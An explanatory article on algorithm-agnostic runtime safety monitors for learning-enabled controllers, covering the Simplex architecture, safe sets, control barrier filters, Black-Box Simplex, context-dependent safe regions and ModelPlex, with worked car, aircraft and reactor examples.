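# Algorithm-agnostic runtime safety monitors for learning systems in vehicles, aerospace and industrial control

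## What is a runtime safety monitor, and what makes it algorithm-agnostic?

A runtime safety monitor is a program or device that measures a machine as it operates and compares the measurements with a limit. If a measurement crosses the limit, another controller takes over, usually a simpler one but sometimes an earlier version of the same software. Engineers have used such arrangements for decades in aircraft, robots and factory equipment. They matter more now because many machines run on trained controllers, and except for small neural networks, nobody has a dependable way to prove these controllers safe before they go into service.

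A reviewer can check conventional control software by finding the lines of code that carry out each written requirement. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training has adjusted until the outputs look right, and no line in it corresponds to "brake before the crossing". Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, is not an adequate substitute for this kind of review. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) reports severe problems of scale and specification when engineers apply it directly to the large models that vehicles and robots increasingly carry. Safety standards can also be strict. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only at a rate of about one per billion flight hours, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical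 Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021).

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) list further problems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A network may encounter objects in service that were not in its training data. This is a case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data seen in service and the data used for training or calibration. An attacker can alter the input in ways no human would notice. Even a correct output may arrive late, because designers optimise the software and graphics processors behind neural networks for average speed, not for the worst case. Engineers must also redo the safety argument after every retraining. When a patch to ordinary code changes a few lines, an engineer can argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining can change every parameter at once, so earlier test results cannot be assumed to hold for the retrained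 controller.

### One car, two controllers

As a car drives towards a wall, sensors measure its speed and its distance to the wall, a controller turns those numbers into a command for the brakes and throttle, and the car responds. This cycle, called the control loop, repeats many times a second. Control engineers call the machine being controlled, here the car, the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that describe it at one instant.

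When a neural network drives the car, it is the *primary controller*, the high-performing but unverified component under supervision. The *backup controller* running alongside it is a simpler, verified program that, in this example, only brakes hard in a straight line. The *monitor* reads distance and speed and checks whether the car could still stop in time after carrying out the network's next command. If it could not, a switch transfers control from the network to the backup controller. The *governor* consists of the monitor, this switching logic and the authority to use it. Engineers call this practice *run-time assurance*.

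Some governors alter the network's command only as much as safety requires, for instance by trimming the throttle. The term *safety filter* covers both these and governors that replace the command outright, since both kinds change only unsafe actions.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has hit nothing, so it is still in the *constraint set*, the states that break no safety rule at this moment. But no brakes could stop it in time, since stopping from that speed takes about 125 metres even at a firm deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The car has therefore left the *safe set*, the states from which some available control action can keep it inside the constraint set from then on. A governor has to act at the edge of the safe set, which engineers work out from the equations of motion and the strength of the brakes.

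The primary controller can be a person instead of software. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Similarly, an automatic system on the F-16 fighter pulls the aircraft out of a dive when the pilot has passed out.

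### Simplex, and the trouble with upgrades

The best-known design of this kind, the *Simplex architecture*, began as a response to the difficulty of changing industrial control software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality. The plant never adopted it because the change meant editing a control program of several hundred lines whose author had left the company, and the last edit had brought the process down at a cost of thousands of dollars.

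The standard protection against computer faults was to run identical software on several computers and take the majority output. This leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two, a bug in the new version produces the majority output.

Sha and colleagues stopped comparing controllers' outputs step by step and looked at the plant instead. Two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both satisfy the same requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep passengers alive. They sorted the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between, which serve as a margin. Their rules cover the plant, the inputs and the outputs, but deliberately put no condition on a controller's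 internals, so that programs with different specifications and internals could pass the same test. Much of what later writers call algorithm-agnostic follows from leaving the internals unconstrained.

An upgrade then happens in stages. The new unit starts up and receives live data, and the system monitors its output without using it. Once the output has settled, the system switches from the old unit to the new one. If several units change together and one of the switches fails, the system can go back to the old units automatically. In a version with three computers, one computer, the leader, controls the plant while the other two check the leader. If the leader breaks the rules, it loses control within twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable.

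The developers demonstrated this on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. They invited audience members to rewrite the control program while it ran and to add any bugs they liked. They reported that these changes could improve the control but never make it worse. It was a good demonstration, but the machine was small and well understood, and the developers were reporting on their own work. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the idea to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

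Learning controllers first appear in this history in Sha's 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Foo's slides on the article, which share its title, describe a system split into a high-assurance part and a high-performance part, and give neural networks as an example of what belongs in the second. They also explain why Sha relies so heavily on one simple component. He models reliability over a time t as R = e^(−kCt/E), where C is the complexity of the software, E is the effort spent on it and k is a constant. According to Foo, a single version built with the whole budget does better "nearly all the time" than a majority vote among three versions, each written by a separate team with a third of the budget.

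I-beams and bridges are not designed this way, and neither, on a closer look, is the formula so one-sided.

Voting becomes more reliable than a single version once that version's own reliability passes about 96 percent, as it must in safety-critical equipment. A better argument against voting, also in the slides, is that nobody has a method to assure that separately written versions fail independently.

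Sha illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. A small verified guard lets the fast program rearrange items but not add, delete or change them, then checks that the list is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. The result is provably correct whatever does the fast sorting, even a person. In control, often nobody can tell whether a given command is correct, so Sha tests only whether the state after the command would still lie within the region that the backup controller can stabilise. The Boeing 777 follows a similar pattern: its new, complex control laws should keep the aircraft inside the envelope of a simpler set derived from the 747.

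### The agnostic claim

Hobbs and colleagues describe a governor that takes in the state x and the primary controller's proposed command, u_des, and outputs the command that reaches the machine, u_act. They state that if u_act keeps the machine in the safe set for every possible u_des, the source of u_des makes no difference. It may be a neural network, a human or a random number generator. A safety argument is *algorithm-agnostic* in this sense when it does not depend on how the primary controller was trained or computes its outputs.

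Verifying safety therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the verification when they change that controller. Avoiding repeated verification is the main benefit for a network that its makers retrain every month.

The claim rests on assumptions about where the primary controller runs and what it can affect. Sha lists three conditions: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one always runs on time, and it works correctly despite all the faults the designers assumed. In the 1995 design, the safety unit handled all communication with the outside, so a faulty program could not bypass it to reach the machine. Nesti and colleagues get a similar separation on a single chip with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that keeps two operating systems apart. The neural network runs under one, and the other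 handles the monitor, the backup controller and the connections to sensors and motors.

Hobbs and colleagues intend run-time assurance to raise confidence in safety, not to replace the need for some confidence in the primary controller. The guarantee covers every command, including terrible ones, but it applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and they note that it becomes invalid when the real machine departs far enough from that model. A poor primary controller repeatedly drives the machine to the edge of the safe set, giving modelling errors more chances to matter. The monitor's frequent interventions also make the machine useless, as they would in a car that braked at every corner.

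### Learned systems and learning systems

A *learned system* has fixed parameters after training, while a *learning system* keeps updating them in service. In principle, the algorithm-agnostic argument covers both because it holds for every command, regardless of which version of the system issues it.

The confidence that Hobbs and colleagues ask for is harder to get when a system is still learning. Engineers can test a system that has finished learning at length, and the results hold until someone updates it or the conditions change. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that nobody knows in advance how a system that is still learning will behave, so nobody can verify its behaviour upfront, even if it happens to be safe. Some of these systems also take random actions to explore their surroundings, which is tolerable in a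 simulator but could be dangerous in a car.

Supervising a learning system therefore often requires two more tools. A *divergence measure* is a number for how far current behaviour, inputs or dynamics have moved from a reference. *Parameter rollback* restores an earlier version of the model's parameters. Rollback does not itself return the machine or plant to a safe state; steering it back is called *physical recovery*.

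### Which parts are generic?

A governor has to measure, apply a limit, intervene and restore. Engineers can reuse part of each job across machines, but they have to work out the rest for each machine.

| Part | What can be generic | What needs knowledge of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Reading sensors, noticing missing signals, computing a divergence measure | Which quantities bear on safety, and which readings are plausible |
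| Limit | The comparison itself, and general methods for computing a safe set | Safety rules, equations of motion, strength of the actuators |
| Intervention | The switch, the timing, the isolation from the primary controller | The backup controller |
| Restoration | Storing and reloading earlier versions | Physical recovery, and when to hand control back |

The right backup controller depends on the system. A ground vehicle can stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its safe fallback may be to circle until someone resolves the problem. For a spacecraft, the fallback may be a safe orbit. The safety limit also depends on the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to operate. For example, a stopping distance calculated for dry asphalt is too short on ice.

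### Independent of the algorithm, not of the machine

People often confuse independence from the algorithm, which means that the safety argument still holds when the primary controller changes, with independence from the domain, which would mean that the same governor also works on a different machine. The term "system agnostic" adds to the confusion. Hobbs and colleagues apply it to one family of safety filters, but write elsewhere in the same article that design in practice ultimately relies on domain-specific knowledge. Both statements are fair if the first refers to the method and the second to a finished governor.

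Nesti and colleagues used one architecture on a pendulum and on a small rover, but had to design the switching rule separately for each. For the pendulum, they could calculate a region from which the backup controller would recover. For the rover, they set limits on its motion and surroundings, because it is hard to write equations that include every dangerous situation. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dependence on the system in *shields*, safety filters that engineers compute from a formal safety rule and a model of all the safety-relevant dynamics of the environment. For chemical plants, which typically lack a precise model, Foo notes that engineers may have to find the recovery region by experiment.

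Conversely, a monitor can be close to domain-independent but not algorithm-agnostic. One that looks for unusual activity among a network's artificial neurons could be used in a car or a chemical plant with little change to its principle, but it can't work if the primary controller is a set of hand-written rules, which has no neurons to monitor.

Physical damage shows the difference between the two ideas most clearly. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha observe in *RSimplex* that Simplex handles software failures well but may not work correctly after a physical failure, because the failure changes the dynamics Simplex was designed for. Suppose the car's brakes lose half their strength. Its stopping distance doubles from 125 metres to 250, and a governor that still uses the old figure will intervene too late, whichever algorithm is driving.

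## How does a monitor decide when to intervene without knowing the learner?

To supervise the car from the earlier example, a governor needs the car's distance from the obstacle, its speed and the strength of its brakes. The only input it needs from the neural network is the next proposed command. The rule for intervening comes from the equations of motion, which are simple enough to solve by hand for a car on a straight road.

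### The constraint set and the safe set

Hobbs and colleagues work with the *double integrator*, a model in which the controller sets the acceleration, and speed and position follow from it. With x₁ for position, x₂ for velocity and u for the commanded acceleration, the model is

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = u,  −1 ≤ u ≤ 1.

A dot means "rate of change of", and the strongest possible braking equals 1 in these units. An obstacle stands at x₁ = 0, and the vehicle approaches it from the negative side. The constraint set contains every state with −x₁ ≥ 0, where the vehicle has not passed the obstacle's position, whatever its speed.

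The safe set contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0, where

h(x) = −2x₁ − x₂² if x₂ > 0, and h(x) = −x₁ if x₂ ≤ 0.

The first formula is a stopping-distance rule. Full braking from speed x₂ takes a distance of x₂²/2, so the vehicle is safe only if at least that much road remains. The second formula applies when the vehicle is standing still or moving away, and is therefore safe anywhere short of the obstacle. The earlier car, two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, satisfies −x₁ ≥ 0 but not h(x) ≥ 0.

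Control theorists call the largest possible safe set the viability kernel. For complicated machines, they usually settle for a smaller region inside it that must be *invariant* under the backup controller, which means that if the state starts in the region, the backup controller keeps it there.

In real units, let d be the distance to the obstacle, v the speed and b the strongest braking. The rule becomes

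h = d − v²/(2b) ≥ 0.

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that can brake at 6 m/s² needs 400/12 = 33.3 metres to stop. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4 metres first, so the governor has to trigger at 37.3 metres.

The extra 4 metres is correct only if the network holds the car's speed constant during the delay. A governor designed without this assumption has to allow for full throttle. If the engine can add 3 m/s², the car reaches 20.6 m/s before the brakes take effect, and the limit increases to 39.4 metres. The examples below use the simpler figure and a stationary obstacle, whereas the following-distance formulas used in traffic allow for a moving vehicle ahead.

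### Two ways to check a command

Both methods, like Sha's test, check the state that the proposed command would produce, which the governor predicts from its model. Checking only the current state would be too late, since a car just inside the limit can be outside it by the next decision.

The first method, which Hobbs and colleagues call the explicit approach, compares the predicted state with a region that engineers have computed beforehand. For the car, the monitor only has to calculate h from the predicted distance and speed and check whether the result is negative.

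Engineers do the hard work before the machine runs, often by looking for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that keeps falling while the backup controller is running. If it falls everywhere inside some contour, the state cannot cross that contour from the inside, so the area inside is invariant. Hobbs and colleagues do this for a weight on a damped spring whose position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. Their function is V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂², and the contour V = 1 is an ellipse that fits inside the permitted square and covers about 69 percent of its area. Some of the states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, and a monitor that relies on the ellipse will intervene there unnecessarily.

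The second method, the implicit approach, needs only a *backup set*, a small region that engineers already know to be invariant. The governor simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and checks that every simulated state lies in the constraint set and that the last one lies in the backup set. For the car, the backup set is "stopped, short of the obstacle". Braking from 20 m/s takes 3.3 seconds, so with steps of a tenth of a second the governor simulates about 35 steps, including the delay, and lets the command through if the car stops short of the obstacle.

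In the spring example, Hobbs and colleagues use the ellipse as the backup set and accept any state from which the backup controller reaches it without leaving the square. This recovers some of the states that the ellipse alone excluded. A longer simulation can therefore make up for a smaller region computed in advance.

Simulation copes better with change than a precomputed region does. If the car turns onto a steeper hill, the governor changes one number in the model, while the region might have to be computed again. But the effect of errors in the model or the sensors grows with the length of the simulated manoeuvre. The simulation also usually checks only separate instants, so the real path could leave the constraint set between two of them. Finer steps or a slightly tighter constraint deal with that.

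### Two ways to intervene

The simpler intervention is the switch described earlier, which makes the car either follow the network's command or brake as hard as it can.

The alternative is to change the command as little as possible. This works most neatly when the machine's equations have the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, so that the command enters linearly. At every step the governor solves

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over the permitted u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

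Here u_des is the proposed command, and the first term of the condition is the rate at which the safety margin h changes. The function α is zero when its input is zero and rises from there, so the condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large, more slowly as it gets smaller, and not at all once it reaches zero. If some permitted command can always satisfy the condition, h is called a *control barrier function*. Minimising a squared distance under linear conditions is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

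The car has only one command, so the quadratic program has a solution that fits on a line. If α(h) = γh, with γ a positive number that the designer chooses, the moving car gets

u_act = the smaller of u_des and −b + bγh/v.

When h reaches zero, the second expression equals −b, which is full braking. A larger γ lets the car get closer before the governor intervenes. The table gives the highest acceleration, in m/s², that each kind of governor allows for a car still travelling at 20 m/s at the stated distance. It leaves out the brake delay and assumes the engine can add at most 3 m/s².

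| Distance to obstacle | Switch | Barrier filter, γ = 0.5 per second | Barrier filter, γ = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| 73.3 m | no limit | 0 | no limit |
| 60 m | no limit | −2 | no limit |
| 43.3 m | no limit | −4.5 | 0 |
| 33.3 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The stopping-distance formula works as h because it contains the speed, which the acceleration command changes directly. Distance alone would not work, even though the safety rule is about distance. Its rate of change is the speed, and the acceleration command does not appear in that, so the governor would have no condition to impose on the command.

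The Robotarium, a laboratory described by Hobbs and colleagues, shows why this type of filter suits an unknown controller. Anyone can submit code over the internet to drive a swarm of small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. The staff cannot verify every submission, and they want each experiment to run as its author intended. Barrier functions and a quadratic program keep the robots from colliding and otherwise leave the users' commands unchanged. The planning model is so simple, with each command setting velocity directly, that it is practical to compute the safe region in advance.

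### Conservatism, computing cost and chatter

Hobbs and colleagues ran all four combinations on the double integrator. The vehicle started at rest 1.75 units from the obstacle, the primary controller commanded full acceleration throughout, and the governor acted ten times a second. The two switching governors behaved almost identically, as did the two barrier filters, which stayed slightly further from the limit because of the α term. On a problem this small, the choice between explicit and implicit checking hardly affects the behaviour, but it does change what the engineer has to design. The implicit methods need a backup controller and a backup set, while the explicit barrier filter needs an invariant region but, in principle, no backup controller.

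The methods differ more in how much computation they need on larger machines. Checking against a stored region takes little computation while the machine runs, but finding the region can become intractable as the number of state variables grows. Simulating one manoeuvre remains feasible for much larger systems. If the governor has to allow for uncertainty, however, it must compute a set of possible futures, a technique called reachability analysis. Nesti and colleagues warn that this may exceed the memory and processing time available on an embedded computer. Barrier filters stay fast as long as the command enters the equations linearly. Otherwise, the optimisation can become a much harder problem whose worst-case running time is difficult to bound.

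A switch can also chatter, flipping back and forth between controllers as the state hovers near the limit. Chatter wears out actuators, makes the ride unpleasant, and can make a machine unstable if the designer has not allowed for it. Designers usually address this with a *latched* governor, which keeps the backup controller active until the state satisfies a separate release condition, stricter than the original limit.

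Hobbs and colleagues state that the smooth output of barrier filters eliminates chatter. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) instead lists chatter among the filters' main weaknesses, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. The car example suggests that both can be right. At 20 m/s, an error of one metre in the measured distance shifts the barrier filter's acceleration limit by 0.15 m/s² if γ is 0.5 and by 0.6 m/s² if γ is 2. The same error can make a switch jump from full throttle to full braking, a change of 9 m/s². The filter responds much less sharply than the switch, but it still passes on some sensor noise. It passes on more when the designer picks a large γ to avoid early interventions, and also at low speed, because v is in the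 denominator of the limit.

A monitor could instead blend the two controllers' commands, giving the backup more weight as the system nears danger. Jäger and colleagues object that a blend is hard to prove safe because the commands may cancel out. If one controller steers left around a post and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

### Why the primary controller can propose anything

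The safety argument is a proof by induction. Let R be a region inside the constraint set that is invariant under the backup controller.

Suppose the machine is in R. The governor predicts the state that the proposed command would lead to. If that state lies in R, the governor passes the command and the machine is still in R at the next step. Otherwise, the governor applies the backup command, which also keeps the machine in R because R is invariant under the backup controller. A machine that starts in R therefore stays there at every step, and since R lies inside the constraint set, the machine never breaks a safety rule.

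In this argument, the monitor only tests the proposed command, so the command's source makes no difference. Barrier filters use the condition on h as the test. The argument covers only safety rules that can be written as a set of permitted states, which limits what governors can enforce.

*Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the proof in two ways. Its governor searches for the smallest correction that respects the constraints and brings the next state into a safe region for every disturbance within a known bound. If none exists, it switches to a backup policy. The backup policy addresses a weakness of plain barrier filters, whose optimisation can have no solution when the actuators are too weak or two constraints conflict.

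The region only has to be *returnable*, which is a weaker requirement than invariance. Under the backup policy, the state may leave the region for a while, provided it breaks no constraint on the way and eventually comes back. A load swinging from a crane might do this as the backup controller brings it to rest. The proof starts from the last moment at which the governor found a suitable correction or a suitable setting for the backup policy. At that moment, the backup policy either was already running safely or had just taken over from a state in the region, so by definition the system respects the constraints from then on. Returnable regions can be simpler to describe and store than invariant ones.

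### What the argument assumes

Each step of the induction relies on an assumption about something outside the primary controller. The next table lists these assumptions and one way each can fail for the car at 20 m/s with its trigger at 37.3 metres.

| Assumption | Example of a failure | Speed at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The dynamics model is right | The model leaves out a 5 percent downhill slope | about 6 m/s |
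| The state estimate is right | The speed sensor reads 18 m/s | about 9 m/s |
| The actuators have the expected authority | The road allows braking at only 3 m/s² | about 14 m/s |
| Everything happens on time | The brakes respond after 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2 | about 8 m/s |
| The backup controller is correct | A sign error opens the throttle | above 20 m/s |
| The machine starts in a safe state | Someone turns the governor on 30 metres from the obstacle | about 9 m/s |

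The slippery road causes the worst of the failures in which the backup controller works correctly. After the delay, 33.3 metres remain, and braking at 3 m/s² over that distance reduces v² from 400 to 200. The car arrives at a speed of √200, or about 14 m/s (roughly 50 km/h).

Designers can allow for this uncertainty when they set the limit. A governor set for braking at 3 m/s² triggers at 70.7 metres and is safe on both roads, but on a dry road it intervenes 33 metres earlier than necessary. Robust barrier functions generalise this approach by requiring the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance in a bounded set. If the set has flat sides and corners, the governor only has to check the corners. But the bound is still an assumption, and an icy road may lie outside it. This is one reason to add a statistical divergence measure, which can detect when the model no longer fits.

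The isolation from the primary controller that Sha requires belongs with these assumptions too.

### Checking the backup controller at run time

The requirement for a verified backup controller is often the hardest to meet. When the machine's equations and constraints are linear, engineers can use a standard method to calculate a backup controller and a switching rule together, but no direct method exists for nonlinear machines. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that checks the backup controller's plans while the machine runs, so neither controller needs to be verified in advance.

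Their governor keeps a stored plan, a sequence of commands that it has already found to be *permanently safe*. This means that if the machine carries out the sequence and then repeats its last command forever, it never leaves the constraint set, whatever disturbance occurs within the assumed bound. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The primary controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller writes a plan that begins with this command and continues with a way to safety.
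3. The monitor checks the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one; otherwise the stored one remains.
4. The machine carries out the first command of the stored plan and keeps the rest for the next cycle.

For the car, a plan might be to accelerate for one step as the network commands, then brake to a standstill. If the next plan turns out to be faulty, the car follows the rest of the last good one. It does the same if either controller hangs or the check takes too long. The induction is now about the plan instead of the state. The first stored plan is permanently safe, and only another permanently safe plan can replace it.

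A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, but it would make the machine useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, which they call transparency. The primary controller keeps control at every step if each of its commands leaves some way to safety, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan. The second condition is hard to meet in practice, so a weak backup controller reduces performance but not safety.

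Mehmood and colleagues first tested the design in a simulation where robots start on a circle and must swap sides while staying at least 1.7 units apart. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, and the researchers deliberately weakened them by cutting the number of iterations. With twelve robots, the monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times. All twelve still reached their targets, and the smallest gap was 1.724 units.

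The second study uses a detailed model of the F-16 fighter, with 16 state variables per aircraft. The primary controller flies every aircraft straight across a circle, so they would all meet in the middle. The backup controller consists of neural networks that compress the large lookup tables of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which engineers had analysed mainly for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, and 500 feet counts as a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet.

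With four aircraft, both arrangements were safe, but the networks alone forced the aircraft 5,342 feet apart, while the governor disturbed their routes less by letting them pass at 1,600 feet. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision. The governor kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart, and the aircraft settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

That half-foot margin shows how closely the result depends on the model. In the F-16 study, the monitor predicts the aircraft's motion with the same equations used to simulate it, and neither the prediction nor the simulation includes wind gusts. Mehmood and colleagues examined uncertainty for seven robots, where computing all possible futures took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, but the robots' equations are linear, unlike the aircraft's. They don't consider the need for an accurate model a serious drawback,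 because conventional control theory needs one too. Accuracy matters more here, however, because verifying the backup controller is left to the run-time check.

The governor may also be too slow. The paper's program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that speed, simulating fifteen aircraft one after another would cover about 7 seconds of flight in each two-second decision interval, which looks short for a manoeuvre across a circle 90,000 feet wide. Parallel computers or faster code could solve this. Missing the deadline would not in itself be dangerous, because the governor would fall back on its stored plan, but if it always ran out of time, it would never let the primary controller do anything new.

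### Safe regions that depend on the context

Jäger and colleagues try to get the accuracy of a run-time check with as little computation as looking up a stored table. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of a planned path along a pavement. The backup controller steers towards a point further along the path. The distance the robot can stray before this stops working depends on how sharply the path bends, so a single region from which the backup works on every bend has to be small.

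They therefore divide the possible curvatures into narrow bands and compute a separate region for each. First they find a small ellipse around the path within which the backup controller provably pulls the robot in, whatever the curvature. Then they divide the space of position and heading errors into cells and use reachability analysis to follow every state in a cell forward. If all the states stay within the one-metre limit and end in the ellipse, they add the cell to the region for that band. They computed the regions before the robot moved, which took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each version of the backup controller.

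While the robot drives, the governor identifies the curvature bands on the stretch of path that a recovery would cover, and keeps only the states that belong to the regions for all of those bands. On a gentle stretch, this excludes far fewer states than a single region for all curvatures would. The method is weakened by its need to estimate curvature from nearby waypoints, because averaging over many waypoints can hide a sharp bend, while using only a few lets noise cause false alarms.

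The design also uses several backup controllers. The tests used two, a slower one with a larger safe region and a faster one with a smaller region. The primary controller keeps control while at least one backup could recover from the predicted state. If neither could, the governor hands over to the last one that qualified, and the governor may switch to the faster one during the recovery. Control returns to the primary controller only once the robot is inside the ellipse, or a slightly smaller copy of it, which prevents chatter.

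The first tests used a simulation with the same equations as the safety analysis. Jäger and colleagues reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs per set-up, and the governor looked one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead. The robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. Having two backup controllers gave a modest gain, letting the primary controller drift 0.44 metres on average before the governor stepped in, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 metres with either backup alone.

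The next tests used a simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, where the robot strayed by up to 3.3 metres when the governor looked one step ahead. With the same setting, the physical robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres, and across all the circular test tracks it broke the one-metre limit 27 times while the governor intervened 48 times. Looking ten steps ahead reduced the violations to three, all when both backup controllers were in use. The robot stayed within the limit in every configuration only when the governor looked fifteen steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. The governor intervened 70 times with that setting.

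The proof was the same for the simulation and the pavement, but its equations left out the real robot's slip and delayed response. A longer look-ahead compensated for both. Jäger and colleagues found the right length by trial, so the guarantee on the physical robot is partly experimental. They propose including slip and delay in the offline analysis, which would replace the tuning with a calculated bound.

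In the last test, the primary controller was a neural network trained to drive by imitating a human operator. With a look-ahead of twelve steps, the robot completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 0.41 metres. The governor intervened about once per run, for roughly a second at a time, not counting activations at the start and end caused by jumps in the planned path.

Over 81,749 decisions on the circular tracks, the governor took an average of 0.028 milliseconds and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds, well within the 50-millisecond control period. Jäger and colleagues cannot yet explain why the maximum was nearly 150 times the average. A measured maximum is weaker evidence than a proven one for a safety argument that depends on timing.

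## What should the monitor measure?

The governors described so far measure only the car's stopping margin, h = d − v²/(2b). The margin's reliability depends on the model, the sensors and the brakes, so engineers often add measurements that test assumptions about them. The four main families of measurement are: distance to the edge of the safe set (which includes the stopping margin), mismatch between predicted and observed motion, shift in the inputs, and difference between the primary controller's actions and those of a reference policy (a rule that turns observations into actions).

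### Distance to the edge of the safe set

The stopping margin uses the car's present state. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, apply the same idea to a predicted path. At each step they calculate

ρ = (smallest distance to any obstacle over the next five steps) − c,

where c is the smallest acceptable gap. A positive ρ means that the vehicle keeps its distance, and a small positive ρ means a near miss. A neural network predicts the path from the last five states, so nobody has to write down the equations of motion. The monitor raises an alarm when the predicted ρ falls below an allowance that grows after recent prediction errors.

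Such a margin measures danger directly, but it misses whatever its inputs leave out. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that must not collide with people. Its monitor can compare the braking distance with the range measured by a laser scanner. No such simple comparison exists for a neural network that recognises pedestrians in camera images. If the network misses someone, d is calculated without that person and the margin stays large. Lin and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that their monitor has error-free data on the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles.

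### A car, an aircraft and a chemical reactor

An aircraft in a dive has a margin much like the car's. If it pulls up along a circular arc at constant speed, it loses v²(1 − cos γ)/a in height, where γ is the dive angle and a is the acceleration at right angles to the flight path. The margin is the height above the ground minus this loss. In a 45-degree dive at 200 m/s, an aircraft pulling up at 39 m/s² (about four times gravity) loses 300 metres.

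In a reactor whose reaction gives off heat, the danger is a runaway. Heat production rises roughly exponentially with temperature, while the cooling jacket removes heat only in proportion to the difference between the reactor temperature T and the coolant temperature T_c. A steady temperature is stable only if a slight rise increases the cooling by more than it increases the heating. If the using up of the reactants is left out, which errs on the safe side, this gives the margin

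m = RT²/E − (T − T_c),

where R is the gas constant and E is the reaction's activation energy, which sets how steeply the rate climbs with temperature. At 350 kelvin with E = 80 kJ/mol, the reactor must stay within 12.7 kelvin of its coolant.

A threshold of 10 would mean 10 metres for the car and the aircraft but 10 kelvin for the reactor. Expressing every margin as the time left to act does not help much, because the car needs 3.5 seconds to stop and the aircraft 4 seconds to level out, but a cooling jacket may need many minutes. Thresholds also do not carry over between machines of the same type. A second reactor with E = 120 kJ/mol has a limit of 8.5 kelvin, so running 10 kelvin above the coolant is stable in the first reactor and unstable in the second. Lin and colleagues likewise set c to 0.3 metres for a small car in a hallway and to 5.4 metres for a race car among other vehicles.

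### Predicted against observed motion

The second family tests the model. If f is the model's prediction of the next state, the residual is

r = x_next − f(x, u),

and a common score is rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ describes the size and correlation of ordinary prediction errors. The score rises when the brakes weaken, the wind picks up or a sensor sticks. It doesn't depend on who chose the command u, so it is as algorithm-agnostic as the stopping margin.

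Its main weakness is that a fault produces no residual until the machine does something the fault affects. Brakes at half strength can still brake gently as commanded, so the score stays at zero until the car needs to brake harder. Small errors are also hard to tell from noise. For example, a 5 percent slope changes the car's speed by only 0.05 m/s in a tenth of a second.

The most rigorous version of this test is *ModelPlex*. Engineers first write the controller and the physics as one program α, which mixes discrete decisions with continuous motion, and then prove a statement of the form

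A → [α*]S.

In words, if the assumptions A hold at the start, the safety condition S holds after any number of repetitions of α. But the proof concerns the model, and any model necessarily deviates from the real world, as Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex*. They therefore derive a run-time test from the same program. The test checks whether the model allows any run from the state x before a control cycle to the observed state x⁺ after it, written ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺). Before the machine runs, a further proof reduces this test to ordinary arithmetic that a monitor can evaluate quickly.

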